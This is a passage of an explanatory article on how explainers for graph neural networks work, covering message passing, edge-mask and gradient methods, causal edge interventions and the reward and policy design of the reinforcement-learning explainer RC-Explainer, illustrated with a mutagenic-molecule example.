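# Explaining graph neural networks with learned edge interventions: how reinforcement-learning explainers work and what they can show

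## What is there to explain in a graph model's prediction?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a graph of a discussion thread, the nodes are users, and an edge means that one user replied to another. The network outputs a class or a number without an explanation. Explainers are methods that try to provide one, usually by scoring the edges of the input graph or selecting a few of them. One family of explainers uses reinforcement learning to train a second network, which learns by trial and error which edges to add or remove, based on how the first network's output changes. The first network is called the target model, and its weights stay fixed.

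### Message passing

Every node starts with a list of numbers that describes it; for an atom, these typically encode the element. The network then updates the numbers layer by layer. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme, which they called message passing. In each layer, every edge carries a message computed from the numbers at its ends, and each node adds up its incoming messages and combines the total with its own numbers. After two layers, a node's numbers depend on everything within two steps of it. After the last layer, a readout function merges all the nodes into one description of the whole graph, which the model uses to compute its prediction. Predicting a label for a single node, such as the subject of one paper in a citation network, requires no readout.

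A single layer is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, a nitrogen atom is bonded to one carbon and two oxygens. We represent carbon by the number 1, nitrogen by 2 and oxygen by 3, and leave out the learned weights for now. The models in this field differ mainly in how they combine the messages.

The simplest rule is a plain sum. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, built the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN, on it:

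$$h_v' = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the node's current list of numbers, $N(v)$ is its set of neighbours, $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned constant and MLP is a small ordinary neural network. With $\epsilon = 0$ and the MLP left out, the nitrogen's new value is 2 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 9. Xu and colleagues chose the sum because it reflects how many neighbours of each kind a node has. The mean of two oxygens is the same as the mean of one, so a model that averages its messages can fail to distinguish the two cases.

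Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, instead scale each message by the degrees of the two nodes. In their graph convolutional network (GCN), the message from $u$ to $v$ has the coefficient $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, where the degree $\tilde d$ is a node's number of neighbours, counting itself. The nitrogen has degree 4, as does the carbon if it is bonded to two other carbons in a ring. Each oxygen has degree 2, so it contributes 3/√8, or about 1.06, and the nitrogen's new value is 2.87.

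A graph attention network (GAT) computes its coefficients from the contents of the nodes. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version in which a small learned function gives each neighbour a score. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose the exponentiated scores are 1 for the nitrogen itself, 1 for the carbon and 2 for each oxygen. The weights are then 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, and the new value is 2.5.

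The rules come apart once somebody deletes the edge to one of the oxygens:

| Rule | Nitrogen, all edges present | Nitrogen, one oxygen edge deleted | Contribution of the remaining oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (GIN) | 9 | 6 | 3, unchanged |
| Degree normalisation (GCN) | 2.87 | 2.18 | rises from 1.06 to 1.22 |
| Attention (GAT) | 2.50 | 2.25 | rises from 1.00 to 1.50 |

Under the plain sum, deleting an edge removes one message and leaves the others unchanged. Under the other two rules, it also changes the weight of every surviving message, so the nitrogen's value falls by less than the deleted message contributed. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) gives a starker example in which each message has a weight of one over the number of neighbours, so deleting two of three edges raises the weight of the third from 1/3 to 1. The meaning of "the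 effect of this edge" therefore depends on the target model's architecture. Even in a GIN, the effect of deleting several edges may not equal the sum of their individual effects, because the MLP that follows the sum is not linear.

### A molecule with nitro groups

The standard example in this literature comes from a dataset of 4,337 molecules, each labelled by whether it is mutagenic (causes genetic mutations) in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Many explanations of these labels centre on the nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens and to the rest of the molecule. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes nitro groups and amino groups (one nitrogen, two hydrogens) as known to be mutagenic, citing a 1991 study of nitro compounds. Later papers on explainers treat the nitro group as the chemical cause that a good explanation should find.

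Papers disagree about whether that cause includes the carbon ring to which such groups attach. Ying and colleagues count it as a success that their method also picks out the ring. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, observe that carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, so they count including one as an error.

The chemistry concerns what molecules do to bacteria, and the target model may rely on something else. In *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer GIN on this dataset, and it classifies about 81% of molecules correctly. They then gave the model fragments of one mutagenic molecule. Its predicted probability of "mutagenic" was 0.72 for a single nitrogen–oxygen bond and 0.95 for both bonds of the nitro group. The probability was 0.31 for the nitrogen–carbon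 bond alone and 0.35 for that bond with a neighbouring carbon–carbon bond. For this molecule, at least, the model responds strongly to the nitro group, which the chemistry also implicates.

### Selecting a few edges from many

These explanations are post-hoc, because they are produced after training and don't change the target model, and local, because each concerns the prediction for one graph. They usually take the form of an explanatory subgraph, a small set of edges that the explainer selects to account for the prediction. A user can take in four highlighted bonds at a glance, but highlighting all 31 bonds in a molecule would not single out any part of it.

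The molecules in this dataset have 30.77 edges on average. Wang and colleagues often let an explainer keep 10% of the edges, rounded up, which for a molecule with 31 edges means four. There are

$$\binom{31}{4} = \frac{31 \cdot 30 \cdot 29 \cdot 28}{4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1} = 31{,}465$$

ways to choose them. A computer could try all of these on one small molecule without much trouble. The difficulty is how fast the number grows. Allow 15 edges and the count passes 300 million; allow any number and it is 2³¹, about 2.1 billion. The Reddit discussion graphs that Wang and colleagues also use have about 595 edges each, and 10% of those can be chosen in more than 10⁸⁰ ways. Every practical explainer is in part a device for not trying them all.

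Search also needs a standard for comparing subgraphs. Two standards are common, and they can disagree. Let $G$ be the whole graph, $S$ the explanatory subgraph and $\hat y$ the class that the target model originally predicted. Sufficiency is how well $S$ alone preserves the original prediction. When the model is run again with every other edge removed, $p(\hat y \mid S)$ should stay close to $p(\hat y \mid G)$. Necessity is how much the prediction changes when $S is removed and the rest of the graph stays, so the drop $p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid G \setminus S)$ should be large.

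Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and the target model needs only one of them to predict "mutagenic". An explanation consisting of one group is sufficient but not necessary, because the model still predicts "mutagenic" when that group is removed. The four nitrogen–oxygen bonds of both groups together would pass both tests, but they would use up the whole budget of four edges. Conversely, a bond may be necessary in the intact molecule yet give almost no support for the prediction on its own. Neither test measures agreement with the annotated nitro group, which is a separate standard called plausibility.

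### Gradients, masks and perturbations

The explainers that need the least computation use gradients. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, also gives the sensitivity of the output to each entry of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 where they don't. The edges with the largest gradients become the explanation. But a bond is either present or absent, and a gradient describes the effect of weakening it very slightly. Ying and colleagues warn that on such all-or-nothing inputs gradients can be very large over very small intervals. Gradients can also be close to zero where the model is already nearly certain, even if deleting the bond would overturn the prediction. In the molecule that Wang and colleagues analyse, a gradient method ranks the nitrogen–carbon bond first, which they call a spurious correlation because that bond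 often accompanies a nitro group. Their figure of 0.31 shows only that the bond is not sufficient alone. It does not show what deleting the bond from the whole molecule would do.

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, learns a mask. Each edge gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts the weights by gradient descent to keep the original prediction probable:

$$\min_M \; -\log p\big(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big)$$

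$A$ is the adjacency matrix, $M$ holds one adjustable number per edge, $\sigma$ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Added penalties push the total weight down and each weight towards 0 or 1, and the method then discards the edges with low weights. This replaces a search through billions of subgraphs with one smooth optimisation. During the optimisation, however, the target model receives graphs with fractional bonds. The derivation also treats edges as independent and assumes a convexity that neural networks lack, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, though they argue that the method works well in practice.

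GNNExplainer has to start afresh for each graph, but PGExplainer, from Luo and colleagues, trains one network to produce the masks for many graphs. For each edge, that network takes the target model's final numbers for the two end nodes and returns the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. Training samples graphs from these probabilities and penalises any difference between the target model's prediction on the sample and its original prediction. Explaining a new molecule then takes one pass through the trained network, and Luo and colleagues report that this is up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer. Once the probabilities are set, though, the method draws each edge separately, so it cannot directly express that two bonds belong in the explanation together or not at all.

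Perturbation methods change the graph and record what the target model does. Wang and colleagues describe several. CXPlain learns what each feature contributes by blanking it out. PGM-Explainer alters nodes at random and fits a statistical model of which alterations go with which predictions. SubgraphX searches through subgraphs and rates each by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a player's contribution over the groups it could join. All of these methods use interventions, which means they set the input graph directly, for example by removing an edge, and run the target model again. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023) similarly defines an intervention as assigning a value to a variable. The word "causal" in the names of several explainers refers to this operation.

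### Choosing edges one at a time

Reinforcement-learning explainers also work by intervention, but they train a network to select the interventions. *Parametric Generative Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2024) describes them as treating the addition or removal of nodes and edges as strategies and the target model's probabilities as rewards. It groups them with explainers that handle each graph separately, but that description poorly fits the method of Wang and colleagues, who train one policy on all the training graphs and then apply it to new ones.

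The terms state, action, policy and reward come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. The state is the set of edges chosen so far, which starts empty in the method of Wang and colleagues. An action adds one of the remaining edges. The policy is the trained network that gives each candidate edge a probability of being chosen next, and the reward is the number returned after each choice, which the policy is trained to increase. For a molecule with 31 edges, the first step offers 31 actions and the second offers 30. After four steps, the state is the finished four-edge explanatory subgraph.

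In the mutagenic molecule, a policy might first add one nitrogen–oxygen bond, which brings the target model's probability to 0.72, and then the other, which brings it to 0.95. The edge effect of the second bond, given the first, is the difference, 0.23. Wang and colleagues compute the reward from such changes in the target model's output, so a choice that raises the probability of the original prediction becomes more likely in later rounds of training. Training requires no correct explanations for the policy to imitate, and the reward does not use chemists' knowledge of nitro groups.

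## In what sense can an edge cause a prediction?

A policy that is rewarded according to changes in the target model's output learns from interventions, and Wang and colleagues call what it measures a causal effect. The term comes from causal inference, the study of how to determine what an action would change. Such effects are usually hard to measure. They are easy to measure in a trained network, but stating exactly what is affected takes more care.

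### Running the model twice

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to separate acting from observing. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among cases where $X$ equals $x$, while $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ if somebody set $X$ to $x$, regardless of what normally determines it. Rain is more likely on days when many people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas does not bring rain. The weather forecast influences who carries an umbrella, and the do-operator removes that influence.

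The individual causal effect of a treatment is the difference between one unit's outcome with the treatment and its outcome without it. Nobody can observe this difference directly in a patient, who cannot both take a drug and not take it at the same time, so medical trials compare averages over groups. A target model, however, has fixed weights and, with any random components switched off, always returns the same output for the same graph, so an experimenter can run it with and without an edge and subtract one output from the other. No hidden factor can distort the comparison, because the experimenter chose both graphs and the output depends on nothing else.

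For a subgraph $G_K$ of $K$ edges, Wang and colleagues define the treatment as feeding $G_K$ to the model and the control as feeding it an uninformative reference, written $\emptyset$. The effect is

$$Y(do(G_K)) - Y(do(\emptyset))$$

An edge's effect is the change in the model's output when the edge is added to a control graph, so it depends on the control. The target model outputs a probability of 0.31 for a lone nitrogen–carbon bond. If it also outputs 0.31 for the empty reference, adding that bond has no effect. With the nitrogen–carbon bond as the control, adding the neighbouring carbon–carbon bond raises the probability to 0.35, an effect of 0.04.

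Wang and colleagues do not use this plain difference, because it makes no reference to the class $\hat y$ under explanation and can lead to degenerate explanations. They replace it with a difference in information:

$$A(G_K \mid \hat y) = I(do(G_K); \hat y) - I(do(\emptyset); \hat y)$$

$I$ is mutual information, $I(G;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G)$, the amount by which knowing the graph $G$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about the prediction $Y$. $H(Y)$ appears in both the treatment and control terms and cancels, so the formula compares how uncertain the prediction remains under each.

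They then set $I(do(G_K); \hat y)$ equal to the ordinary $I(G_K; \hat y)$. The operator doesn't change the value here, because nothing inside the model determines its input. There are no links into the input to cut, and the model gives the same output for a graph that somebody set as for the same graph found in the data. The operator does define the question, which is how the model responds to a graph it is given. A lone nitrogen–carbon bond is not a molecule in the dataset, so we can learn how the model responds to it only by feeding it to the model, not from frequencies in the data. The operator changes the numbers only when a question concerns one edge and leaves the rest of the graph unspecified.

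### Three claims about one bond

"This bond matters for mutagenicity" can mean that the bond is associated with the label in the data, that it changes the model's output, or that it causes mutations in bacteria. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Consider an invented dataset of 100 molecules in which only the nitro group causes mutations, and a nitrogen–carbon bond usually accompanies it.

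| The molecule contains | Number of molecules | Mutagenic |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro group and nitrogen–carbon bond | 45 | all |
| Nitro group only | 5 | all |
| Nitrogen–carbon bond only | 10 | none |
| Neither | 40 | none |

Of the 55 molecules with the bond, 45 are mutagenic (82%). Of the 45 without it, 5 are (11%).

One target model, the nitro model, outputs 0.95 for "mutagenic" if the molecule contains a nitro group and 0.05 otherwise. A second, the shortcut model, does the same for the nitrogen–carbon bond, regardless of whether the molecule has a nitro group. The shortcut model still classifies 85 of the 100 molecules correctly. The real network that Wang and colleagues explain is right about 81% of the time on its own dataset, so its accuracy doesn't rule out that it relies on a shortcut.

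| Claim about the nitrogen–carbon bond | How to test it | Nitro model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is associated with the label | Count molecules | 82% against 11% | 82% against 11% |
| It changes the model's output | Delete it from a molecule that has both, and rerun the model | 0.95 to 0.95, no effect | 0.95 to 0.05, effect of 0.90 |
| It causes mutations | Expose bacteria to suitable compounds | No | No |

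For the shortcut model, the intervention correctly selects a chemically irrelevant edge. A benchmark that scores explanations against annotated nitro groups would count this as the explainer's error, although the error is in the target model. It would also give a full score to an explainer that highlighted the nitro group, even though that explanation of the shortcut model would be false.

Real networks are more complicated than either of these. In message passing, the nitrogen–carbon bond is also the route by which information about the nitro group reaches the ring. In the plain-sum example, deleting that bond lowers the nitrogen's value from 9 to 8 even though both oxygens remain. A network that had learned to recognise nitro groups could respond to that change, so an effect for the nitrogen–carbon bond does not prove that the network has learned a shortcut. The molecule without the bond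 may also be out of distribution, in which case part of the response may come from its being unlike the training graphs.

### Observational and interventional relevance

Many explainers for ordinary tabular data ask how much one feature matters when the others may take any value, which means averaging over the others. There are two ways to do this. Let $c = 1$ mean that the nitrogen–carbon bond is present, and let $R$ be the rest of the molecule:

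$$\text{observational: } E[f(1, R) \mid c = 1] \qquad\qquad \text{interventional: } E[f(1, R)]$$

The observational average uses only molecules that have the bond, while the interventional average uses every molecule in the dataset, with the bond inserted where it is missing. The nitro model's average output is 0.50 over all 100 molecules and 0.79 over the 55 that have the bond, because most of those also have a nitro group. The observational method therefore gives the bond a relevance of 0.29, even though the model never uses it. Inserting the bond in every molecule and changing nothing else leaves the average at 0.50, so the interventional relevance is zero.

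In *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (2020), Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum argued that the interventional average is the right one for explaining an algorithm. They distinguished a feature in the world from the number that enters the algorithm. Features in the world may cause one another or share a cause, but overwriting one input number leaves the others unchanged. An intervention on an input therefore leaves the remaining inputs with their usual distribution, as the unconditional average assumes. They aimed the argument at explainers based on Shapley values, whose developers had treated the unconditional average as a convenient approximation to the conditional one.

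The interventional average can combine features that never occur together in the data. The observational average avoids most such combinations, but it gives credit to inputs that the model ignores. I would use the interventional average, as Janzing and his co-authors recommend, to explain how the model works, and the observational average to learn what the presence of a bond predicts about a molecule.

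The choice between these averages does not arise when an explainer sets every edge of one graph, because nothing is left to average over. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues could equate their two information terms.

### Are gradients merely associational?

Wang and colleagues argue that explainers using gradients or attention-like scores treat the link between input and prediction as an association, and so can hardly distinguish causal edges from non-causal ones. Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, also classify gradient methods as association-based, although they describe a gradient as the sensitivity of a prediction to the input.

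That description counts against the classification. The gradient for one entry $a$ of the adjacency matrix is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = \lim_{\delta \to 0} \frac{f(a) - f(a - \delta)}{\delta}$$

The formula compares two settings of one edge with everything else held fixed, and it does not use frequencies from the dataset. The nitro model has no term for the nitrogen–carbon bond, so its gradient for that bond is zero, however often the bond accompanies nitro groups. When a gradient method ranks that bond first in a real network, the network's output must respond to a small change in the bond, so correlation in the data cannot be the whole explanation. The output responds either because training produced a shortcut or because the bond carries messages from the nitro group.

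The better objection is that weakening an edge slightly can have a very different effect from deleting it. Suppose the model's probability is $\sigma(10a - 5)$, where $a$ is the edge's weight and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With the edge present ($a = 1$), the probability is 0.993 and the gradient is 0.066. Extending that slope to a full deletion ($a = 0$) predicts that the probability will fall to about 0.93, but it actually falls to 0.007.

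The label is also a poor fit for GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, since both learn from how the target model responds to altered graphs. PGM-Explainer alters the graphs at random, which produces the same kind of evidence that researchers use to draw causal conclusions from randomised trials.

### Gem, OrphicX and CXGNN

Other explainers attach the word "causal" to different quantities. Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, start from Granger causality, a definition based on prediction. One variable Granger-causes another if leaving it out of the available information makes the other harder to predict. Their method, Gem, scores an edge $e$ by the rise in the target model's loss when they delete it from the full graph $G$:

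$$\Delta_e = \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G \setminus e)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G)\big)$$

Gem's score measures the effect of an intervention, even though it is named after Granger causality. Gem runs the model on the graph with and without an edge, using the graph without the edge as the control. Behnam and Wang object that Granger causality cannot establish which variable is the cause and which is the effect. That objection is fair for passively recorded data, but it does not apply to Gem, because a model's output cannot cause its own input.

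A bigger problem is that $y$ in the formula is the true label, not the model's prediction. If the shortcut model calls a harmless molecule mutagenic with probability 0.95 because of its nitrogen–carbon bond, the usual logarithmic loss is 3.00 with the bond and 0.05 without it. The bond therefore scores −2.94 and ranks last, even though it produced the prediction. Gem's score measures how much an edge contributes to a correct answer, which matches its contribution to the prediction only when the model is right.

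Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that edges do not contribute independently, and they add rules to compensate. For mutagenic molecules, they require the selected edges to be connected, because a chemist expects a functional group. They consider this rule unnecessary for graphs of cells in tissue. They then train a second network to reproduce the resulting explanations. For a new molecule, that network estimates which edges matter without deleting any.

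Lin, Lan and colleagues, in *OrphicX*, move the intervention away from the edges altogether. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph into a few numbers per node and reconstructs it from them. They divide those numbers into causal factors $Z_c$ and spurious factors $Z_s$, and assume a diagram in which both kinds of factor determine the edges, while the edges and the node attributes $X$ determine the prediction. They treat $X$ as a confounder, a common influence on the factors and the prediction, and remove its influence with Pearl's backdoor adjustment:

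$$P(y \mid do(Z_c)) = \sum_X P(y \mid Z_c, X)\,P(X)$$

An ordinary conditional probability would weight the attributes by $P(X \mid Z_c)$. Here the operator changes the result because $Z_c$ is only part of what determines the input. Training favours factors with a large causal influence on the prediction, and a decoder turns them into a mask over the edges. With the paper's settings, a single estimate of that influence averages the target model's output over 25,000 combinations of sampled factors, attributes and reconstructed graphs.

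OrphicX queries the target model, but its causal claim is about three unnamed numbers per node. That claim holds only if the assumed causal diagram is right, and it does not necessarily apply to the edges the user sees. Deleting one of those edges and rerunning the model would be a separate test.

Behnam and Wang write that Gem and OrphicX "are not causal explanations in essence", and they class the method of Wang and colleagues as merely inspired by causality. They want an explanation to uncover the intrinsic causal relation between a subgraph and the label. In their example, a house-shaped motif determines a graph's label but usually sits on a tree, so the target model may learn to recognise the tree. If it does, a faithful explanation of the model should name the tree, because the house explains how the data came about, not how the model makes its prediction.

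The CXGNN method builds a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and some background noise. The variables are the labels of a reference node and its neighbours, and small neural networks replace the equations. An intervention sets a neighbour's label. CXGNN trains one such model around every node, scores each node by the probabilities its model assigns, and returns the neighbourhood of the highest-scoring node as the explanation.

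Neither of the paper's two algorithms includes a step that runs the target model, so that model can affect the explanation only if the user supplies its predicted label. On that reading, CXGNN would give the same explanation for the nitro model and the shortcut model on any molecule they classify alike. CXGNN does intervene on the causal model that Behnam and Wang built, but these interventions do not test the network being explained.

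The experiments do not settle the question in CXGNN's favour either. On 500 graphs that join a house to a tree, CXGNN recovered exactly the right nodes in 99.4% of cases, while the method of Wang and colleagues never did. But the rival explanations contained every node of the house, and the house made up only 45% of the selected nodes. For a five-node house in a twelve-node graph, that means selecting about eleven nodes. A poor choice of explanation size would therefore account for the failures, which Behnam and Wang attribute to spurious correlations. CXGNN's training algorithm also takes node labels as input. If it used the labels in these synthetic graphs, it had access to the correct explanation, because a node is labelled 1 if it belongs to that explanation and 0 otherwise.

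### From the model to molecules and patients

*A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general criticism of treating a whole subgraph as one cause. It examines methods that train graph networks to rely on causal parts of the data. These methods often merge many nodes and edges into a single variable called "the causal subgraph" or "the confounder". Suppose one merged variable contains $a$ and $b$ and another contains $c$ and $d$, where $a$ causes $c$ and $d$ causes $b$. Each merged variable then contains a cause of something in the other, so no single arrow between them is correct.

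This kind of merging can break two assumptions behind standard causal inference. The causal Markov assumption is that, once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything it does not affect (provided there are no hidden common causes). The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no independencies beyond those the Markov assumption implies. Gao and colleagues write in their introduction that merging "inevitably" violates these assumptions, but their formal proposition is only that it does so "in certain cases", which they prove with a counterexample. A later theorem gives conditions under which merging is safe, including that direct causes of the label must not share a variable with anything else.

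Their experiments fit the weaker claim. They trained six kinds of graph network on synthetic data with known causes. Adding confounders lowered accuracy, and holding the confounding part fixed restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Accuracy fell again when they wrongly treated more of the confounding part as causal.

This criticism does not undermine the edge effects of a fixed target model. Entries of an adjacency matrix do not cause one another when an experimenter sets them, so the effect of inserting four edges together is well defined. The criticism applies when someone reads those four edges as the cause of mutagenicity in the world, where parts of a molecule depend on one another. Gao and colleagues estimate that accurate causal modelling of Citeseer, a citation dataset, would take several thousand interventions. A computer can easily run a trained network that many times, but thousands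 of experiments on real compounds or patients would be much harder to carry out.

*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) describes a case in which it would have been dangerous to confuse the causes of a model's prediction with the causes of a patient's outcome. Models that predicted the risk from pneumonia learned to rate patients with asthma as lower-risk, because the hospitals in the training data had treated those patients more aggressively. Changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in such a model's input would raise the predicted risk, so the asthma input does cause the lower prediction. But a doctor who concluded that asthma protects patients might withhold the treatment that had kept them safe.

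The first version of the same review nevertheless credits the reinforcement-learning explainer of Wang and colleagues with identifying drug combinations that brought substantial therapeutic benefit, although each drug alone had little effect. Wang and colleagues describe experiments on three graph-classification datasets and list results for predictive accuracy, contrastivity, sanity checks and visual inspections, none of which measures a benefit to patients. Even if the explainer did find two drugs that jointly raised a model's predicted response, that would be a hypothesis to test in a laboratory or a clinical trial. Mesinovic and colleagues themselves warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal terms without rigorous evidence, and propose separating causally inspired architectures from causally validated discoveries.

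## How does a trained policy choose the edges?

Wang and colleagues call their explainer RC-Explainer, short for Reinforced Causal Explainer. The idea of adding edges one by one according to their effects comes from Causal Screening, a simpler method that five of the six authors had described in *Causal Screening to Interpret Graph Neural Networks* (2021). Causal Screening tries every candidate edge and keeps the best one, so it has no policy to train.

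RCExplainer, without the hyphen, is a different method, which Bajaj and colleagues introduced in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021). It looks for a counterfactual explanation, which is a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction. It uses the target model's decision regions to keep the explanation stable when the graph contains some noise.

### Greedy search in Causal Screening

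For a molecule with 31 bonds, Causal Screening first feeds the target model 31 graphs of one bond each and keeps the bond with the largest effect. It then tries that bond together with each of the other 30, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has as many bonds as the user asked for. Choosing four bonds takes 31 + 30 + 29 + 28 = 118 trials, compared with 31,465 for testing every set of four. In symbols, the edge chosen at step $k$ is

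$$e_k^* = \arg\max_{e \,\in\, G \setminus S_{k-1}} A(e \mid S_{k-1}, \hat y)$$

where $S_{k-1}$ is the set of edges chosen so far and $A$ is the edge effect on the original class $\hat y$. This greedy search never looks ahead and never takes an edge back, so it can miss the best set of four.

The candidates include every unchosen edge, wherever it lies in the graph. Wang and colleagues describe each new edge as connecting to the previous selection, but neither this formula nor RC-Explainer's list of actions requires a connection. *GISExplainer* (2024), which also screens edges greedily, considers only edges that touch the current subgraph. One failure that Wang and colleagues report comes from Visual Genome, a dataset whose graphs describe photographs, with objects as nodes and relations as edges. To explain the prediction "surfing", RC-Explainer chose "surfboard on water" and later "footprint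 on sand", which share no object, so a connection rule would have blocked the second choice.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for replacing greedy search with a policy: the search takes a lot of computation on large graphs, and it starts afresh on every graph, so nothing it finds in one molecule helps with the next. *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* (2023) likewise lists Causal Screening as non-inductive, meaning it does not carry over to unseen cases.

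### The effect of adding one edge

RC-Explainer keeps Causal Screening's measure of an edge effect. It is the same difference in information as for a whole subgraph, except that the control is the set $S$ of edges already chosen instead of the empty reference. The effect of a new edge $e$ is therefore the amount by which it reduces the remaining uncertainty:

$$A(e \mid S, \hat y) = H(\hat y \mid S) - H(\hat y \mid S \cup \{e\})$$

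Wang and colleagues compute the remaining uncertainty as $H(\hat y \mid S) = -p(\hat y \mid G)\ln p(\hat y \mid S)$, where $G$ is the full graph. Substituting this into both terms gives

$$A(e \mid S, \hat y) = p(\hat y \mid G)\,\ln\frac{p(\hat y \mid S \cup \{e\})}{p(\hat y \mid S)}$$

The effect is positive if the new edge makes the original class more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. The factor $p(\hat y \mid G)$ is the same for every edge of one graph, so it does not affect their ranking, but it gives more weight in training to graphs that the target model classifies confidently.

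Wang and colleagues call $H(\hat y \mid S)$ a conditional entropy, but ordinary entropy sums over all the classes and treats them equally. Suppose an edge lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.50 to 0.05. The prediction becomes more certain, so ordinary entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20, and the edge would score +0.49 even though it pushes the prediction towards the opposite class. The formula above gives −2.30 if $p(\hat y \mid G) = 1$. This score is more useful for explaining one particular class, although "mutual information" is then a loose name for it.

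Because of the logarithm, the effect depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.90, since both double the probability and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The effects of $K$ edges added in sequence sum to $p(\hat y \mid G)\ln[p(\hat y \mid S_K)/p(\hat y \mid \emptyset)]$, which is the effect of the whole subgraph compared with the empty reference. The order of the edges doesn't change this total, but it can change each edge's share.

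### From effects to rewards

RC-Explainer treats screening as a Markov decision process, the usual framework for reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Choosing edge $e_k$ in state $S_{k-1}$ gives the state $S_k = S_{k-1} \cup \{e_k\}$. No action removes an edge or ends the sequence early, so if a user asks for ten edges and only four matter, the policy still has to choose six more. Wang and colleagues observe that the policy picks edges at random once it has selected the most influential ones.

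The reward combines the edge effect with a check on the enlarged subgraph:

$$R(S_{k-1}, e_k) = A(e_k \mid S_{k-1}, \hat y) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the target model predicts } \hat y \text{ for } S_k \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Two rewards can be calculated from the probabilities that Wang and colleagues give for their mutagenic molecule. Both calculations below assume that the target model gives the full molecule a probability of 1 for "mutagenic".

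| Bond already chosen | Bond added | Probability of "mutagenic" | Edge effect | Class term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen–oxygen | Second nitrogen–oxygen | 0.72 to 0.95 | 0.277 | +1 | 1.277 |
| Nitrogen–carbon | Carbon–carbon | 0.31 to 0.35 | 0.121 | −1 | −0.879 |

The effects are ln(0.95/0.72) and ln(0.35/0.31). Both bonds raise the probability, so both effects are positive, but the carbon–carbon bond gets a negative reward because the model still predicts "non-mutagenic". The two rewards differ by 2.156. The class term accounts for 2 of that, and the difference between the effects accounts for the other 0.156.

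The class term also makes the reward jump at the decision boundary. Starting from the nitrogen–carbon bond at 0.31, an edge that raised the probability to 0.51 would earn 1.498, while one that raised it to 0.49 would earn −0.542. Above the boundary, even a harmful edge can earn a positive reward. If an edge lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, its effect is −0.547, but the model still predicts "mutagenic" and the reward is 0.453. With two classes, an edge that keeps the prediction at the original class always earns a positive reward. The new probability is at least 0.5 and the old one at most 1, so the effect is at least ln 0.5, or −0.693, and the class term adds 1.

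While the prediction is still wrong, the effect outweighs the class term only if the edge multiplies the probability by more than $e$, about 2.72. An edge that raised the probability from 0.15 to 0.45 would receive a small positive reward of 0.099.

### The policy network

The reward for an edge is available only after the edge has been tried, so the policy network has to choose each edge using the graph, the edges selected so far and the class being explained.

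It contains a graph neural network of its own, $g$, which has trainable weights. As Wang and colleagues describe it, $g$ runs on the full graph and produces a list of numbers for each node. To represent a candidate edge, the policy joins the lists for the edge's two ends, adds any features of the edge itself, such as the type of bond, and passes the result through a small neural network:

$$z_e = \mathrm{MLP}_1([z_v \,\|\, z_u \,\|\, x_e])$$

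The symbol $\|$ means placing one list after another. For the molecules, each atom has a list of 32 numbers, so the two atoms joined by an edge contribute 64, which the network reduces to 32.

A second small network then gives the candidate a score. Its inputs are $z_e$ and $z_S$, a summary of the nodes in the current explanatory subgraph:

$$s_e = \mathrm{MLP}_{2,c}([z_e \,\|\, z_S])$$

The subscript $c$ means that each class has its own scoring network. When the target model predicts "mutagenic", the policy uses that class's network, which has learned only from molecules with that prediction. A nitrogen–oxygen bond can therefore score high as an explanation of "mutagenic" and low for "non-mutagenic". A softmax over the remaining edges turns the scores into probabilities.

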